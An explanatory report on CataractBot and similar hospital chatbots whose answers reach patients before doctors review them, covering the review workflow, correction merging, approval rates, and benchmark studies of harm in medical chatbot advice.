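# Expert review of health chatbot answers after the user has received them

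## What does it mean to review a health chatbot's answer after sending it?

Some health chatbots answer a patient's question within seconds and leave the checking for later. A doctor, nurse or other expert reads the answer when the patient already has it, then confirms it or sends a correction. Mohit Jain, a principal researcher at Microsoft Research in India, demonstrates the idea in Ho and Jain's *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop*, a recorded talk that Microsoft Research dates to March 3, 2026. A patient asks over WhatsApp when hair-washing is safe after cataract surgery, an operation in which a surgeon replaces the clouded lens of the eye. The chatbot replies that three days is long enough. A question mark accompanies the reply, because no doctor has read it yet. The surgeon receives the question and the reply at the same time, marks the reply as incomplete and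 types a bit of shorthand for "two weeks". The patient gets a notice that the earlier answer was invalid, and then a properly worded message advising against washing hair for two weeks, with a green tick to show that the doctor has verified it. (Later in the talk Jain gives the first figure as two days. Either way it was too short by more than a week.)

The chatbot in the demonstration is CataractBot, which Microsoft Research built with Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore. It runs at three Sankara hospitals, in Bangalore, Hyderabad and Jaipur. According to Ho and Jain's talk, more than 3,000 patients used it over nine to twelve months, and it answered more than 10,000 questions, with more than 20 doctors checking the answers. Microsoft's *HealthBots* page also lists related chatbots for cancer patients, people with diabetic eye disease and community health workers. For the community health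 workers' chatbot, the reviewers are the nurse-midwives who supervise the workers, rather than doctors.

In post-delivery review, an expert checks a health chatbot's answer after the patient has received it. The answer is unverified until the expert responds. A verified answer is either one that an expert has confirmed or a new one written from the expert's correction. The review gap is the time between delivery and the expert's confirmation or correction, and most arguments about the design are about what happens during this time.

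### Where the first answer comes from

The first answer comes from a language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to write replies by predicting one word after another. Its replies read fluently whether or not they are true. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes false answers partly to the training text, which does not label statements as true or false. A model can learn to spell because spelling follows regular patterns, but a particular person's birthday follows none, so a model that has not learned the date can only guess. When the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one member of their team, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

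The usual tests encourage guessing, since a guess can score a point while a blank can't. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. A later model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time, yet it got almost as many right (22%, against 24% for o4-mini). Both models are old, but the comparison shows how much a chatbot can reduce its wrong answers by declining to answer.

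General medical knowledge may also not match what a particular hospital does, and a better model does not solve this by itself. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from Sankara. The most common cataract surgery worldwide is phacoemulsification, which breaks up the lens with ultrasound, but Sankara's doctors often prefer a manual operation through a small incision because it costs less. Patients also ask about Indian foods and when they can resume ayurvedic nasal therapy.

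CataractBot therefore takes its medical and logistical answers only from a knowledge base, a collection of documents that hospital staff have approved. The collection holds consent forms, standard procedures, frequently asked questions and instructions for before and after surgery. Software cuts the documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the patient's question in the same way, finds the three closest passages, and gives them to the language model with an instruction to answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. If the passages don't contain an answer, the patient gets a fixed "I don't know" response. Before the first trial, a doctor and a patient coordinator (who handles scheduling and general guidance) collected 153 real questions over a week and graded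 the system's answers. The team then corrected the instructions and the documents, and went through the whole process three times.

Answers built this way can still be wrong, partly because the search may fetch the wrong passages. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts inspected what a typical system retrieved for 200 medical questions. Across the 16 top-ranked passages for each question, only 21.8% were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage. With the retrieved passages, the share of GPT-4o's responses that the experts rated as factual fell from 68% to 62%. When the search missed necessary evidence, the models tended to leave out points that they had included when answering without documents.

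These percentages do not apply to CataractBot. Kim and colleagues searched a broad medical collection, which is much harder than searching one hospital's papers on one operation, and the two models they examined closely are now dated. When they tested an improved version of retrieval on nine models, the two strongest did no better with it than with no documents. This suggests that a strong model needs little help with textbook medicine, but it would still need the hospital's documents to answer questions about the hospital's rules.

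The model may also add something that the documents do not contain. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024), a 24-week study of CataractBot, describes a patient who typed only "Reports?". The chatbot replied that the test reports had already gone to the surgical team, but it had no access to patients' records and so had no basis for saying so. Such inventions were rare. More often, answers left something out. For example, the documents did not cover which light yoga postures are safe after surgery, and no general document could tell a patient which blood-sugar level to maintain before the operation.

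Doctors do not always agree on which answer is correct. Jain's hair-washing exchange is a demonstration, but Sachdeva and colleagues found a similar real one. CataractBot told a user to wait 10 days before a "head bath", and an operating doctor approved the answer, but another doctor changed it to two weeks. The correction was added to the knowledge base alongside the older advice. After that, the chatbot sometimes answered "10 days", sometimes "2 weeks" and sometimes "10-14 days", and individual doctors kept correcting it according to their own preferences. In Scotland, NHS Lothian's *Advice following Cataract Surgery* (2025) tells patients to wash their hair as normal and to try to keep soap and shampoo out of their eyes.

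So a correction does not always mean the first answer was dangerous, or even false. In a later paper on the same trial, *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot*, Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) write that factual corrections to medical answers often reflected the doctor's own preference. Counting corrections therefore overestimates harm. The patient still has good reason to want that preference, since it comes from the surgeon responsible for the eye.

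### When the expert checks

Under pre-delivery review, an expert checks each answer before the user can see it. The user has to wait until an expert is free, but someone has read every answer they receive, though the expert may miss mistakes. Google tested this kind of review with a version of AMIE, its experimental diagnostic chatbot. The system drafts a message to the patient, and a primary care physician edits or accepts it before it goes out. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), the physicians accepted the message, sometimes after editing, in 93.3% of test scenarios. Checking took about 40% less of their time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier, comparable study.

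In post-delivery review, the chatbot answers the user immediately and an expert checks the answer later. Safety depends partly on the user, who has to notice that the answer is unverified, decide whether they can wait for the review, and look at their phone again when a correction arrives. It also depends on the experts, because any answer they don't get to stays unverified.

In a sampled audit, experts check only a portion of the answers, usually to find out how well the system is working. If they read one in twenty, chosen at random, then over a few months they will get a fair estimate of the error rate and can fix the weak parts of the knowledge base. But there is a 95% chance that no expert will ever read a particular patient's wrong answer, and even if one does, the audit may not include telling the patient. The audit therefore gives users some assurance about the service as a whole,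 but not about the specific answer they received.

The length of the review gap depends a good deal on how the experts spend their day. Alan, a French health insurer, added a chatbot called Mo to its medical chat service in the summer of 2024. Members could already use that service to reach a physician from 7 am to midnight every day, according to *Conversational Medical AI* (2024). Doctors whose job is to answer messages could check a chatbot's replies much sooner than surgeons who look at their phones between operations.

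*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) nearly eliminated the gap between answer and review. One hundred patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE before an urgent care appointment while a physician watched live through a shared screen. The physician could interrupt if the patient seemed at risk of harm or became very distressed, but never needed to, and spoke to the patient straight after the chat to correct any errors. Patients saw unverified answers, but only for the length of a conversation. This required a physician's full attention for every chat, which is hard to imagine in a hospital that turned to a chatbot because its doctors had no time.

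### Why the designers chose to answer first

The work at Sankara began with a shortage of doctors' time. India has about seven doctors for every 10,000 people, according to Ho and Jain's talk. In July and August 2023, before building CataractBot, Ramjee and colleagues interviewed four ophthalmologists and two patient coordinators at the hospital for about 45 minutes each. A doctor there might see around 50 patients and perform around 10 cataract operations in a day, and could not be reached for hours during surgery. Patients repeatedly phoned the coordinators about schedules and with medical questions for the doctor. Those who got no reply asked friends or searched online, where they could find bad information or advice that only partly applied to them. Patients go home with a written discharge summary, but they struggle to read it just after eye surgery.

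The team considered showing patients only verified answers but decided against it, because they thought a delay would send people back to the telephone and the search engine, which the chatbot was supposed to replace. Answering first also suits the doctors, who can confirm or correct answers over lunch or a coffee while the patient already has something to go on. If doctors had to review answers before delivery, patients would have to wait without one whenever the doctor was in the operating theatre.

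The argument is sensible, but the team had little evidence for it when they made the choice. They relied on interviews with six staff members at one hospital, who described what patients do. No patients took part, and the paper gives no count of the calls or searches. The first trial, with 49 patients and attendants (the relatives or friends who accompany them), offers some support, since people who received an "I don't know" response turned to Google, friends and family. But some participants with urgent questions also used Google to double-check the unverified answers, so a quick reply did not always stop them from searching.

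### The objection

The user may act on a wrong answer before any expert has read it. For example, a patient who reads on the third day after surgery that they can shower after three days could do so before the surgeon reviews the answer, and a correction would then come too late. The label and the promise of review help only if the patient waits, and a patient who is willing to wait has less need of an instant answer.

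How much this matters depends on whether the answer is too permissive or too cautious. In Jain's example, the chatbot allowed something too early. If it had said two weeks when the surgeon would have allowed three days, the patient would have lost only some comfort. Ramjee and colleagues record an overly cautious answer, which warned that coughing on the day of surgery was dangerous because it raises the pressure in the eye. The doctor said coughing was completely fine, and the user complained of having been alarmed for no reason. A later correction can largely repair that kind of harm.

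Timing matters as much. One attendant in the trial pointed out that if a patient needs eye drops every two hours, a reply that takes longer than that comes too late. The attendant was complaining about slow verification, which is a fair reason to send a first answer quickly. But the same delay makes it risky to rely on a later correction, because a mistake about the drops would affect at least one dose before the reviewer could catch it.

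Defenders of answering first can argue that the answer should be compared with what the patient would have done otherwise. An unverified answer drawn from the hospital's own documents is probably better than a search engine, but it adds a risk for someone who would have rung the ward or left their hair unwashed until the next appointment. The interviews at Sankara suggest that many patients would have searched online, but they don't show how many would have called or waited. Ramjee and colleagues proposed an experiment to compare their design with one that sends only verified answers. They had chosen cataract surgery as a low-stakes starting point because it is short, straightforward and usually successful, and they accepted that for something like cancer treatment it may be better to make the patient wait.

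## How does an answer go from unverified to verified?

During the 24-week trial, a user asked CataractBot whether the patient could eat oily food. The chatbot suggested continuing with a regular diet. An expert disagreed and typed back that oily food after surgery could lead to "cough n strain on d eyes", so the user ended up with different advice. Sachdeva and colleagues give this exchange as an example of a correction that reflects an expert's own preference.

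### The first ten seconds

Users can write or speak in English, Hindi, Kannada, Tamil or Telugu. Software transcribes any speech and translates the question into English before searching the knowledge base. GPT-4 writes an answer from the three passages found and, in the same step, labels the question as medical, logistical or small talk. A question about oily food is medical, while one about when to arrive at the hospital is logistical. GPT-4 has instructions to choose medical or logistical if the label is in doubt, so an expert will see the message. Medical questions go to the surgeon who will operate on the patient, and logistical ones go to a patient coordinator.

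GPT-4 shortens any answer longer than 700 characters to fit WhatsApp's limit. The software then translates the answer back into the user's language. All of this took 9.3 seconds on average in the 24-week trial. The answer arrives with a question mark and three suggested follow-up questions. GPT-4 writes these suggestions without consulting the knowledge base, so some users in the pilot tapped a suggested question and got an "I don't know" response.

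Translation can go wrong in both directions. Ho and Jain report that translation software in the chatbot for community health workers turned Antara, an injectable contraceptive, into "Antarctica". Ramjee and colleagues found that doctors in CataractBot's pilot, who saw only the English text of spoken questions, had trouble deciphering some of them. The doctors also read the answers only in English, so a patient who asks in Tamil receives a machine translation that no expert has read, even after a doctor has approved the English version. About 13% of the messages in the 24-week trial were in Indian languages.

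### The doctor's three choices

The surgeon gets a WhatsApp message with the user's question, the chatbot's answer, some basic details about the patient and the names of the documents the answer is based on. The question "Is the answer accurate and complete?" appears below these, with three buttons: Yes, No and Send to Patient Coordinator.

If the surgeon taps Yes, a green tick replaces the question mark on the user's copy of the answer. The wording stays the same. The user also gets a notice that quotes the answer and says an expert has verified it. Without the notice, users could easily miss a small icon changing on an old message.

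If the surgeon taps No, a red cross replaces the question mark, and the user gets a message to wait for a corrected answer. Experts tap No both for false answers and for answers that only lack a detail, so at first the user doesn't know which part to distrust. This stage is usually short. In the 24-week trial, experts typed their correction an average of 1.6 minutes after tapping No. But some never typed one, despite the reminders, and the users waiting for those corrections still had only the red cross and the message to wait.

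The third button is for questions that the chatbot has sent to the wrong kind of expert. Coordinators have a matching button that sends a question to the doctor. Doctors mostly used theirs to delegate simple medical questions, such as which light meal to eat before surgery. Sachdeva and colleagues examined 60 of the questions that experts had forwarded and found that the chatbot had labelled every one correctly. In their later paper, they count only nine real labelling errors in the whole trial.

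Delegating a question about a light meal is reasonable and saves a surgeon's time. It also lets a coordinator, who is not a doctor, verify a medical answer, which then gets the same green tick as if a surgeon had approved it.

### How a correction becomes a new answer

The expert who objected to oily food only had to send a rough note, which GPT-4 used to rewrite the answer. The model receives the user's question, its own first answer and the doctor's note, with instructions to update the answer "by taking the doctor's correction into account" and return only the new version. The user then receives that version with a green tick.

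Doctors who corrected CataractBot's answers did not see the final wording. Ramjee and colleagues made this choice so that each answer would need only one round of checking, but it left experts in the pilot sometimes unsure whether CataractBot had interpreted their corrections correctly. Only the senior surgeon who maintains the knowledge base could see the final wording, and only after the user had received it.

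In the longer trial, Sachdeva and colleagues tested the merging by checking 60 corrections at random, and judged that GPT-4 had incorporated every one properly. They conclude that the doctors do not need to see the merged answer. The check is good evidence that serious failures were uncommon, but it can't rule them out. If one merge in twenty had gone wrong, a random sample of 60 would still have had about a 5% chance of containing no faulty ones. Experts made 301 corrections in the trial, so a handful of faulty merges could have gone out with a green tick.

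In a later experiment, reported in *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine Sankara ophthalmologists to answer common questions about cataract surgery in several ways. In one of them, the doctors typed instructions and GPT-4o revised a draft answer, showing its additions in green and its deletions in red. The doctors gave 134 instructions, and the researchers found five instances in which the model did not do quite what the doctor had asked. One doctor told it to remove the third sentence, and it removed the second. Another asked it to remove everything "from eating onwards", and it removed two more sentences than the doctor intended.

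The doctors caught these mistakes because they could see the changes, and they then repeated the instruction or went back to the earlier version. CataractBot's doctors would not have had the chance to catch such mistakes.

The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. Counting sentences is hard for a language model, whereas CataractBot's doctors mostly supplied a missing fact, which is easier to work into an answer. Both models are also old, and a current one would probably delete the right sentence more often. But a hurried doctor's note can be ambiguous even for a better model. If an answer gives one waiting period for hair-washing and another for swimming, a note that reads only "2 wk" could apply to either. CataractBot's merging instructions don't include a step for asking the doctor which one was meant.

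Sending the doctor a copy of the merged answer, with the changes highlighted and no reply required, would be an easy safeguard. It would add to the many messages doctors already get on their phones, and some would ignore it, but a doctor who had just typed the correction would be well placed to notice if it had gone into the wrong sentence.

The merging step also treats whatever the doctor types as a correction, even when it is a question. When a user's message was unclear, experts sometimes wrote replies like "Please repeat the question, what do you mean?" or asked for the patient's hospital number. CataractBot passed these requests on but could not hold a multi-turn conversation, so users who supplied the missing information got another "I don't know" response.

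### When the doctor does not reply

Surgeons at Sankara operate two or three days a week and rarely check their phones on those days, so CataractBot escalates questions that go unanswered. If the operating doctor has not responded within three hours, it also sends the question to a second doctor and notifies the first. Either doctor can then respond. After six hours without a response, it sends both a reminder. At 8 am, noon and 4 pm, it also sends both a list of every question that has waited for more than six hours. The same process applies to coordinators.

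For example, if a user asks about oily food at 9 am and the surgeon is in the operating theatre, the second doctor gets the question at noon. Both doctors get a reminder at 3 pm, and the question appears on the 4 pm list. A question asked at 8 pm would reach the second doctor at 11 pm and trigger a reminder at 2 am, so a doctor probably won't answer it until it appears on the 8 am list.

In the 24-week trial, 52% of medical questions and 69% of logistical ones were escalated to a second expert. The operating doctor could still answer after escalation, and in the pilot the second doctor verified only about 24% of the medical answers.

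An escalated question may go to a second doctor who has never met the patient. Ramjee and colleagues found that these experts did not know the patients' circumstances and could give only generic replies. Even the operating surgeons sometimes lacked information, because CataractBot's message did not include the patient's medical history. One surgeon, asked what a patient should eat before coming in, did not know whether the patient was diabetic.

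Microsoft has published the code behind CataractBot as *BYOeB*, short for Build Your Own expert Bot. According to the project's description, an expert needs to verify every response. The code includes scripts that escalate questions and send reminders, but these can only prompt the experts.

### How corrections enter the knowledge base

Once the user has the corrected advice about oily food, the hospital has to decide whether to give it to other patients. At 8 pm each day, a senior cataract surgeon receives a spreadsheet of questions and corrected answers by email. The surgeon marks each row Yes or No and can rewrite the answer. The surgeon should leave out answers that apply to only one patient, such as an appointment time. At 3 am, the software adds the approved rows to a separate document in the knowledge base. GPT-4 has instructions to prefer this document when it conflicts with the hospital's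 original papers.

This is how the chatbot learns from its experts, and doctors in the pilot thought that its answers improved. In the 24-week trial, the surgeon approved about seven in ten of the answers and edited roughly half of those. Entries in the knowledge base were on average 84% longer than the operating experts' answers, mostly because the surgeon had added information. The surgeon could also remove information. One doctor had told a user that the patient could read after surgery if comfortable with their existing glasses, but the entry for future patients said only that they could resume reading.

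Some edits changed the advice itself. When an attendant asked about using a sewing machine after the operation, the operating doctor recommended waiting a month. The senior surgeon changed this to "around 3 weeks" for the knowledge base, so the next person to ask would probably get a different answer from the verified one the attendant received. The new answer would again start out unverified, although in Jain's more recent demonstration, the chatbot also reuses approved answers.

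The update can also spread a mistake. In the pilot, the senior surgeon approved an entry with an extra digit in the hospital's telephone number, and CataractBot sent the wrong number to three users before anyone fixed it. GPT-4 had instructions to prefer the newer document, so it would have chosen the faulty entry over a correct number in the hospital's own papers. Each of the three answers should also have gone to an expert for checking, but an extra digit is easy to miss in a familiar-looking number.

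Correcting the entry protected later users but not the three who already had the wrong number, because the update process has no step for finding people who received an earlier version. CataractBot logs its messages, so a hospital could search the logs for everyone who got a faulty answer and send a correction. This would be essential for a wrong dose, though it may not be worth the trouble for a telephone number.

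The conflicting advice on head baths arose without anyone making an obvious error. The senior surgeon added the two-week correction without removing the older 10-day advice, so CataractBot's answer depended on which passages the search found. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend giving the senior surgeon an overview of the knowledge base before anything new goes in. They also suggest a separate section for each doctor, so that patients get their own surgeon's advice. In their earlier paper, they also suggest standard answers with blanks for each doctor to fill in, such as the number of days before a head bath.

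Separate sections would suit advice that depends on the surgeon's preference, because the chatbot would give patients the same figure as the surgeon who operated on them. Separate sections would help less when the question goes to a second doctor, who might change the first doctor's figure. Facts that apply to the whole hospital, such as a telephone number, should stay in one shared entry, because a mistake could more easily go unnoticed if there were several copies.

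### What "verified" certifies

A green tick guarantees only that one expert responded to the answer. If the expert tapped Yes, they agreed with the English text. If they typed a correction instead, GPT-4 wrote the text that carries the tick, and the expert did not necessarily approve that text.

A doctor can answer Yes without fully agreeing with the chatbot's answer. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, one doctor would have advised waiting two weeks before a head bath, but left unchanged a draft that allowed one after a week because it was "not completely wrong". A doctor checking CataractBot's answers between operations could easily apply the same standard, and the patient would still see a green tick.

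Experts also approved answers that contained no advice. They tapped Yes on 48 of the 241 "I don't know" responses to medical and logistical questions, according to the counts in Sachdeva and colleagues. Yes is supposed to mean "accurate and complete", though the experts may have meant that the chatbot was right to decline. A user who sees a tick on such a response learns only that an expert read the question and added nothing.

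The tick does not establish the hospital's policy either. Sankara's doctors approved both 10 days and two weeks, and the chatbot had no rule for choosing between them. A doctor in Sharma and colleagues' experiment pointed out that a hospital would want all its surgeons to give the same date for a follow-up visit. Someone would have to choose that date before the chatbot could give it consistently. The senior surgeon came closest to doing this, but reviewed individual corrections afterwards and had no overview of the existing entries.

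Requiring several experts to agree would make verification more reliable. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the community health workers' chatbot does this for questions that its knowledge base cannot answer. The chatbot sends the question to several nurse-midwives and uses the most common reply. If fewer than three give a relevant reply, or the vote is tied, it asks additional nurse-midwives. Doctors must approve the result before it enters the knowledge base. The designers chose this method because nurse-midwives have only 18 months of training. It protects against one person's mistake or unusual opinion, but it would not catch an error that most of them share, and it takes several people's time for each question.

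Official documents are not always a reliable check either. When field staff tested that chatbot with 374 questions, nine of its answers were inaccurate, and three of those came from discrepancies in government-approved documents, including inconsistent doses. The team had doctors supply the right answers and instructed the chatbot to prioritize the newer entries.

None of this shows how often a verified answer is true. Sachdeva and colleagues counted an answer as accurate when an expert tapped Yes, so their accuracy figures can't show when the expert was wrong. How much this matters depends on the question. Advice about hair-washing or oily food depends on the surgeon's preference, so a tick is useful mainly for showing that the surgeon agrees. But a telephone number can be wrong even if an expert approves it, and a user given a number with an extra digit would probably find out only by dialling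 it.

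## How many of the answers turn out to need correction?

In CataractBot's 24-week trial, doctors rejected about one in ten of the medical answers they received for checking, excluding "I don't know" responses. Other figures from the trial look better or worse, depending on what the researchers counted.

### What the experts approved and rejected

The CataractBot pilot ran from November 2023 to January 2024. Its 49 users sent 343 messages, including 225 medical questions and 87 logistical ones. Ramjee and colleagues report that doctors approved 157 of the medical answers (70%) and coordinators approved 51 of the logistical ones (59%). Experts edited 91 answers. CataractBot answered "I don't know" 57 times, so at least 34 of the edited answers must have contained some information.

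The longer trial ran from December 2023 to May 2024, with 318 users and 1,992 messages. Of these, 195 were small talk, which experts do not check. The replies to the other 1,797 went to review. Experts marked 1,347 of them Yes (75%) and 319 No (18%), and gave no verdict on the remaining 131. The later paper by Sachdeva and colleagues breaks these totals down by type of reply:

| Type of reply | Total | Yes | No | No verdict |
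|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, with an answer | 1,150 | 1,033 | 112 | 5 |
| Medical, "I don't know" | 118 | 32 | 83 | 3 |
| Logistical, with an answer | 406 | 266 | 62 | 78 |
| Logistical, "I don't know" | 123 | 16 | 62 | 45 |
| All | 1,797 | 1,347 | 319 | 131 |

In the paper's headline result, doctors rated 1,065 of the 1,260 medical answers that got a verdict (84.5%) as accurate and complete. This figure counts 32 "I don't know" responses as successes and 83 as failures, although none of them gave the patient any medical information.

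Nearly half of the No verdicts (145 of 319) were for "I don't know" responses, which can frustrate patients but don't give them wrong advice, such as to wash their hair too early. Among the 1,150 medical replies that did contain an answer, doctors marked 112 No, or 9.7%. (The paper prints 10.8%, apparently because it divides by the 1,033 approved answers instead of all 1,150.) Coordinators rejected a larger share of the logistical answers they judged, 62 of 328, or 19%.

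Participants asked an average of about four medical questions each. If the rejections were spread evenly across users, someone who asked four questions had roughly a 30% chance of getting at least one answer that the doctor later rejected.

### Who got "I don't know"

Sachdeva and colleagues attribute 37.5% of the "I don't know" responses to gaps in the knowledge base and about 29% to questions that only the patient's records could answer. Another 22% followed unclear or incomplete questions. In the pilot, one attendant asked whether the anaesthesia would be general or local and got "I don't know", but would have been content to hear that nearly all cataract operations at the hospital use local anaesthesia.

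The chatbot answered "I don't know" to about 13% of all medical and logistical questions, compared with 19% of questions in Indian languages and 27% of spoken ones. In the pilot, most people who sent voice messages were older patients who had difficulty reading, so the patients with the fewest other sources of information were probably the most likely to get no answer at first.

### What the experts changed

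In the 24-week trial, 66% of the corrections to medical answers added information, and the corrected answers were on average 18% longer than the originals. About 9% of all corrections contained a question for the user, and 4% referred the user elsewhere, for example to the insurance desk.

Some of these corrections can't have helped much. An attendant in the pilot asked whether it was safe to postpone the operation until February and got an "I don't know" response. The doctor's correction was "Please come and check". The attendant was annoyed because the patient had already had a full eye examination and another visit would take two or three hours.

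Factual corrections were much less common. Sachdeva and colleagues put them at 7.8% for medical answers, but it is unclear what this is a percentage of. Elsewhere they count 187 corrections to medical answers, but 14 out of 187 would be 7.5% and 15 would be 8.0%. Sixteen out of 205 would give 7.8%, but they report no group of 205 medical corrections. Either way, there were about 15 factual corrections for 1,150 medical answers. As with oily food and head baths, many of these reflected a particular doctor's preference. Similarly, 77% of edits in the pilot added missing information and 11% corrected facts.

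The additions can matter for a patient's safety. Suppose a patient asks about pain after eye surgery, and the chatbot correctly replies that some soreness is normal but leaves out the advice to call the hospital if the pain is severe. A doctor who adds that advice is supplying new information, so the change would not count as a factual correction. But without the advice, a patient with an infected eye could stay at home instead of calling the hospital.

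Sachdeva and colleagues found hallucinations, which they defined as information absent from the retrieved documents, in only five answers (0.3%). By that definition, the wrong telephone number in the pilot was not a hallucination, because the mistake was in the knowledge base. An answer that left out a warning would not count either. The low figure is good evidence that GPT-4 usually kept to the documents, but it doesn't show whether the documents were correct or whether the answers included enough of their content.

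### Did the answers get better?

Experts approved 65.6% of the answers in the first four weeks of the longer trial and 84.6% in the last four. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the increase to the growing knowledge base, which is plausible.

Some of the rise came from a fall in "I don't know" responses, whose share dropped by about 8 percentage points over the trial. Because experts rejected most of these responses, the drop would have raised the approval rate even if the quality of the actual answers had not changed. It could account for up to 8 of the 19 points. Better answers may explain the rest, but users may also have asked easier questions, or the experts may have become less strict. One doctor in the pilot said, "I am mostly just saying yes", which could mean that the chatbot had improved or that the doctor had got used to tapping Yes.

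The trial had no comparison group to distinguish between these explanations. A simple test would have been to ask the chatbot the first month's questions again in the last month and have doctors grade both sets of answers without knowing which was which.

### Why approval is not the same as accuracy

The approval rate measures how often one busy expert let an answer stand. To measure accuracy, the researchers would have needed a second doctor to grade the same answers without seeing the first doctor's verdict, and some way to settle disagreements. For example, whether the 10-day answer about head baths counted as accurate depended on which doctor received it.

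The experts also judged each chatbot answer without first writing down what they would have told the patient. This makes omissions easier to miss, because nothing on the screen points to the missing advice. Not all the reviewers were independent of the project. The doctor who received the escalated questions was an ophthalmologist who co-wrote the pilot paper.

Doctors who overlooked mistakes would have made CataractBot look more accurate than it was, while those who tapped No because they disliked the wording or preferred a different waiting period would have made it look less accurate. Ramjee and colleagues suggest that high standards for tone and structure may explain some of the rejections in the pilot.

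The approval rate also does not measure harm. A missing detail about breakfast and a dangerous instruction about eye drops would both get a No. The researchers did not ask experts to rate how serious each mistake was, and they did not report whether any patient acted on a mistaken answer.

### What is known about harm from other models

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; substantially revised in 2026) is a much more careful attempt to measure harm from language models' medical advice. The researchers started with questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, altered the details to protect patients, and chose 100 cases across ten specialties. They also made ten variants of each case by adding or changing details that should not affect the advice.

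For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or telling the patient when to come back. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each of the 4,249 actions separately on a nine-point scale. The advice should include actions rated 7 or more and should not recommend those rated 3 or less. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that carrying it out could. A rating of severe harm stood only if all three physicians agreed on it. Otherwise, the researchers lowered it to moderate.

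In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a serious reaction after an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and its answer was graded as having no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested going ahead with the infusion more slowly, with drugs to prevent another reaction.

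Advice from the 24 main systems had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. In *Independent benchmark* (2026), AMBOSS identifies the system with the lowest rate as its own search tool for clinicians. Among general models, the rate ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, according to Klaus and MacCarthy's *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (2026). For comparison, the researchers scored a doctor who did nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

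Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Most corrections at Sankara also added information, and this finding is a good reason not to dismiss them as minor edits. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one to someone who trusts it. Doctors can miss omissions too. In a randomized part of the study, 101 American physicians worked on these cases. Those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans, but they often left out good suggestions that the model had made.

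The omission count is strict, however. The program that graded the answers agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but it often counted an action as missing if the advice implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might reasonably leave to the doctor who asked. Klaus and MacCarthy go further than the study does when they present the rates as the share of medical advice that could severely harm the people seeking it. Wu and colleagues describe the rates as scores on a selected set of cases, not estimates of how often patients come to harm.

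A model's average score can also hide poor performance on one subject. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omissions from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several questions in one group but 4 on a question about harm reduction, where four of the other five models scored 1. Many of the scores are based on a single response, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

*MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a test by the company Cortico of 20 models on 900 cases, includes models newer than those in the NOHARM tests, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Cortico's own results show that the six best models missed 1.9% to 2.5% of serious cases but treated 27% to 29% of harmless cases as more urgent than they were. For a hospital like Sankara, that kind of caution would mean many unnecessary calls and visits.

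### Why these rates do not apply to CataractBot

The NOHARM range of 3% to 25% for answers that could cause severe harm can't be applied to CataractBot, because the NOHARM cases are difficult problems that had already puzzled a doctor, and the advice had to cover a whole plan of care. A CataractBot user might ask whether they can have coffee before surgery. A good answer needs only a sentence or two, and few answers could do severe harm.

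CataractBot also declines to answer some questions. In the NOHARM test, a model that declined would score like the doctor who did nothing, because it would leave out every necessary action. At Sankara, an "I don't know" response goes to an expert who can supply the answer, so declining is often the safest option, provided the expert replies in time.

Relying on hospital documents does not by itself put CataractBot at the safer end of the range. The tools with the lowest rates in NOHARM also search medical sources before they answer, and as a group they beat the best general models. But EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that in tests by researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two clinical search tools, including on 100 real questions from physicians. The better approach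 seems to depend on the tools and the questions, and neither study tested a chatbot confined to one hospital's documents on one operation.

Physicians had written or checked every version of the cases in NOHARM, yet all the models did worse when irrelevant details changed. CataractBot's task was harder in one respect, because patients' messages are much messier than those cases. In the pilot, Ramjee and colleagues counted 65 badly formed questions, such as "Tomorrow operation When should come No phone call received yet?", and CataractBot answered 45 of them appropriately.

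A hospital could still use the NOHARM method. Two or three surgeons, working separately, could list what the answer to each common question must include and must not recommend, and rate how much harm each mistake could do. They could then grade the chatbot's uncorrected answers against those lists. At Sankara, the surgeons would first have to agree on how long a patient should wait before a head bath.

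## What happens between delivery and correction?

A CataractBot user gets an answer in about ten seconds, then waits for an expert to confirm or correct it. In the 24-week trial, Sachdeva and colleagues measured a mean wait of 160 minutes, with a standard deviation of 135 minutes. The pilot's mean was almost the same, at 163 minutes, with a standard deviation of 172 minutes.

### How long users waited

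The mean is a poor guide to how long any one user will wait, because response times vary so widely. In the longer trial, 52% of medical questions still had no response after three hours, when CataractBot passed them to a second doctor. The doctors' overall mean response time was only 159 minutes, so they probably responded to many of the other questions well within three hours.

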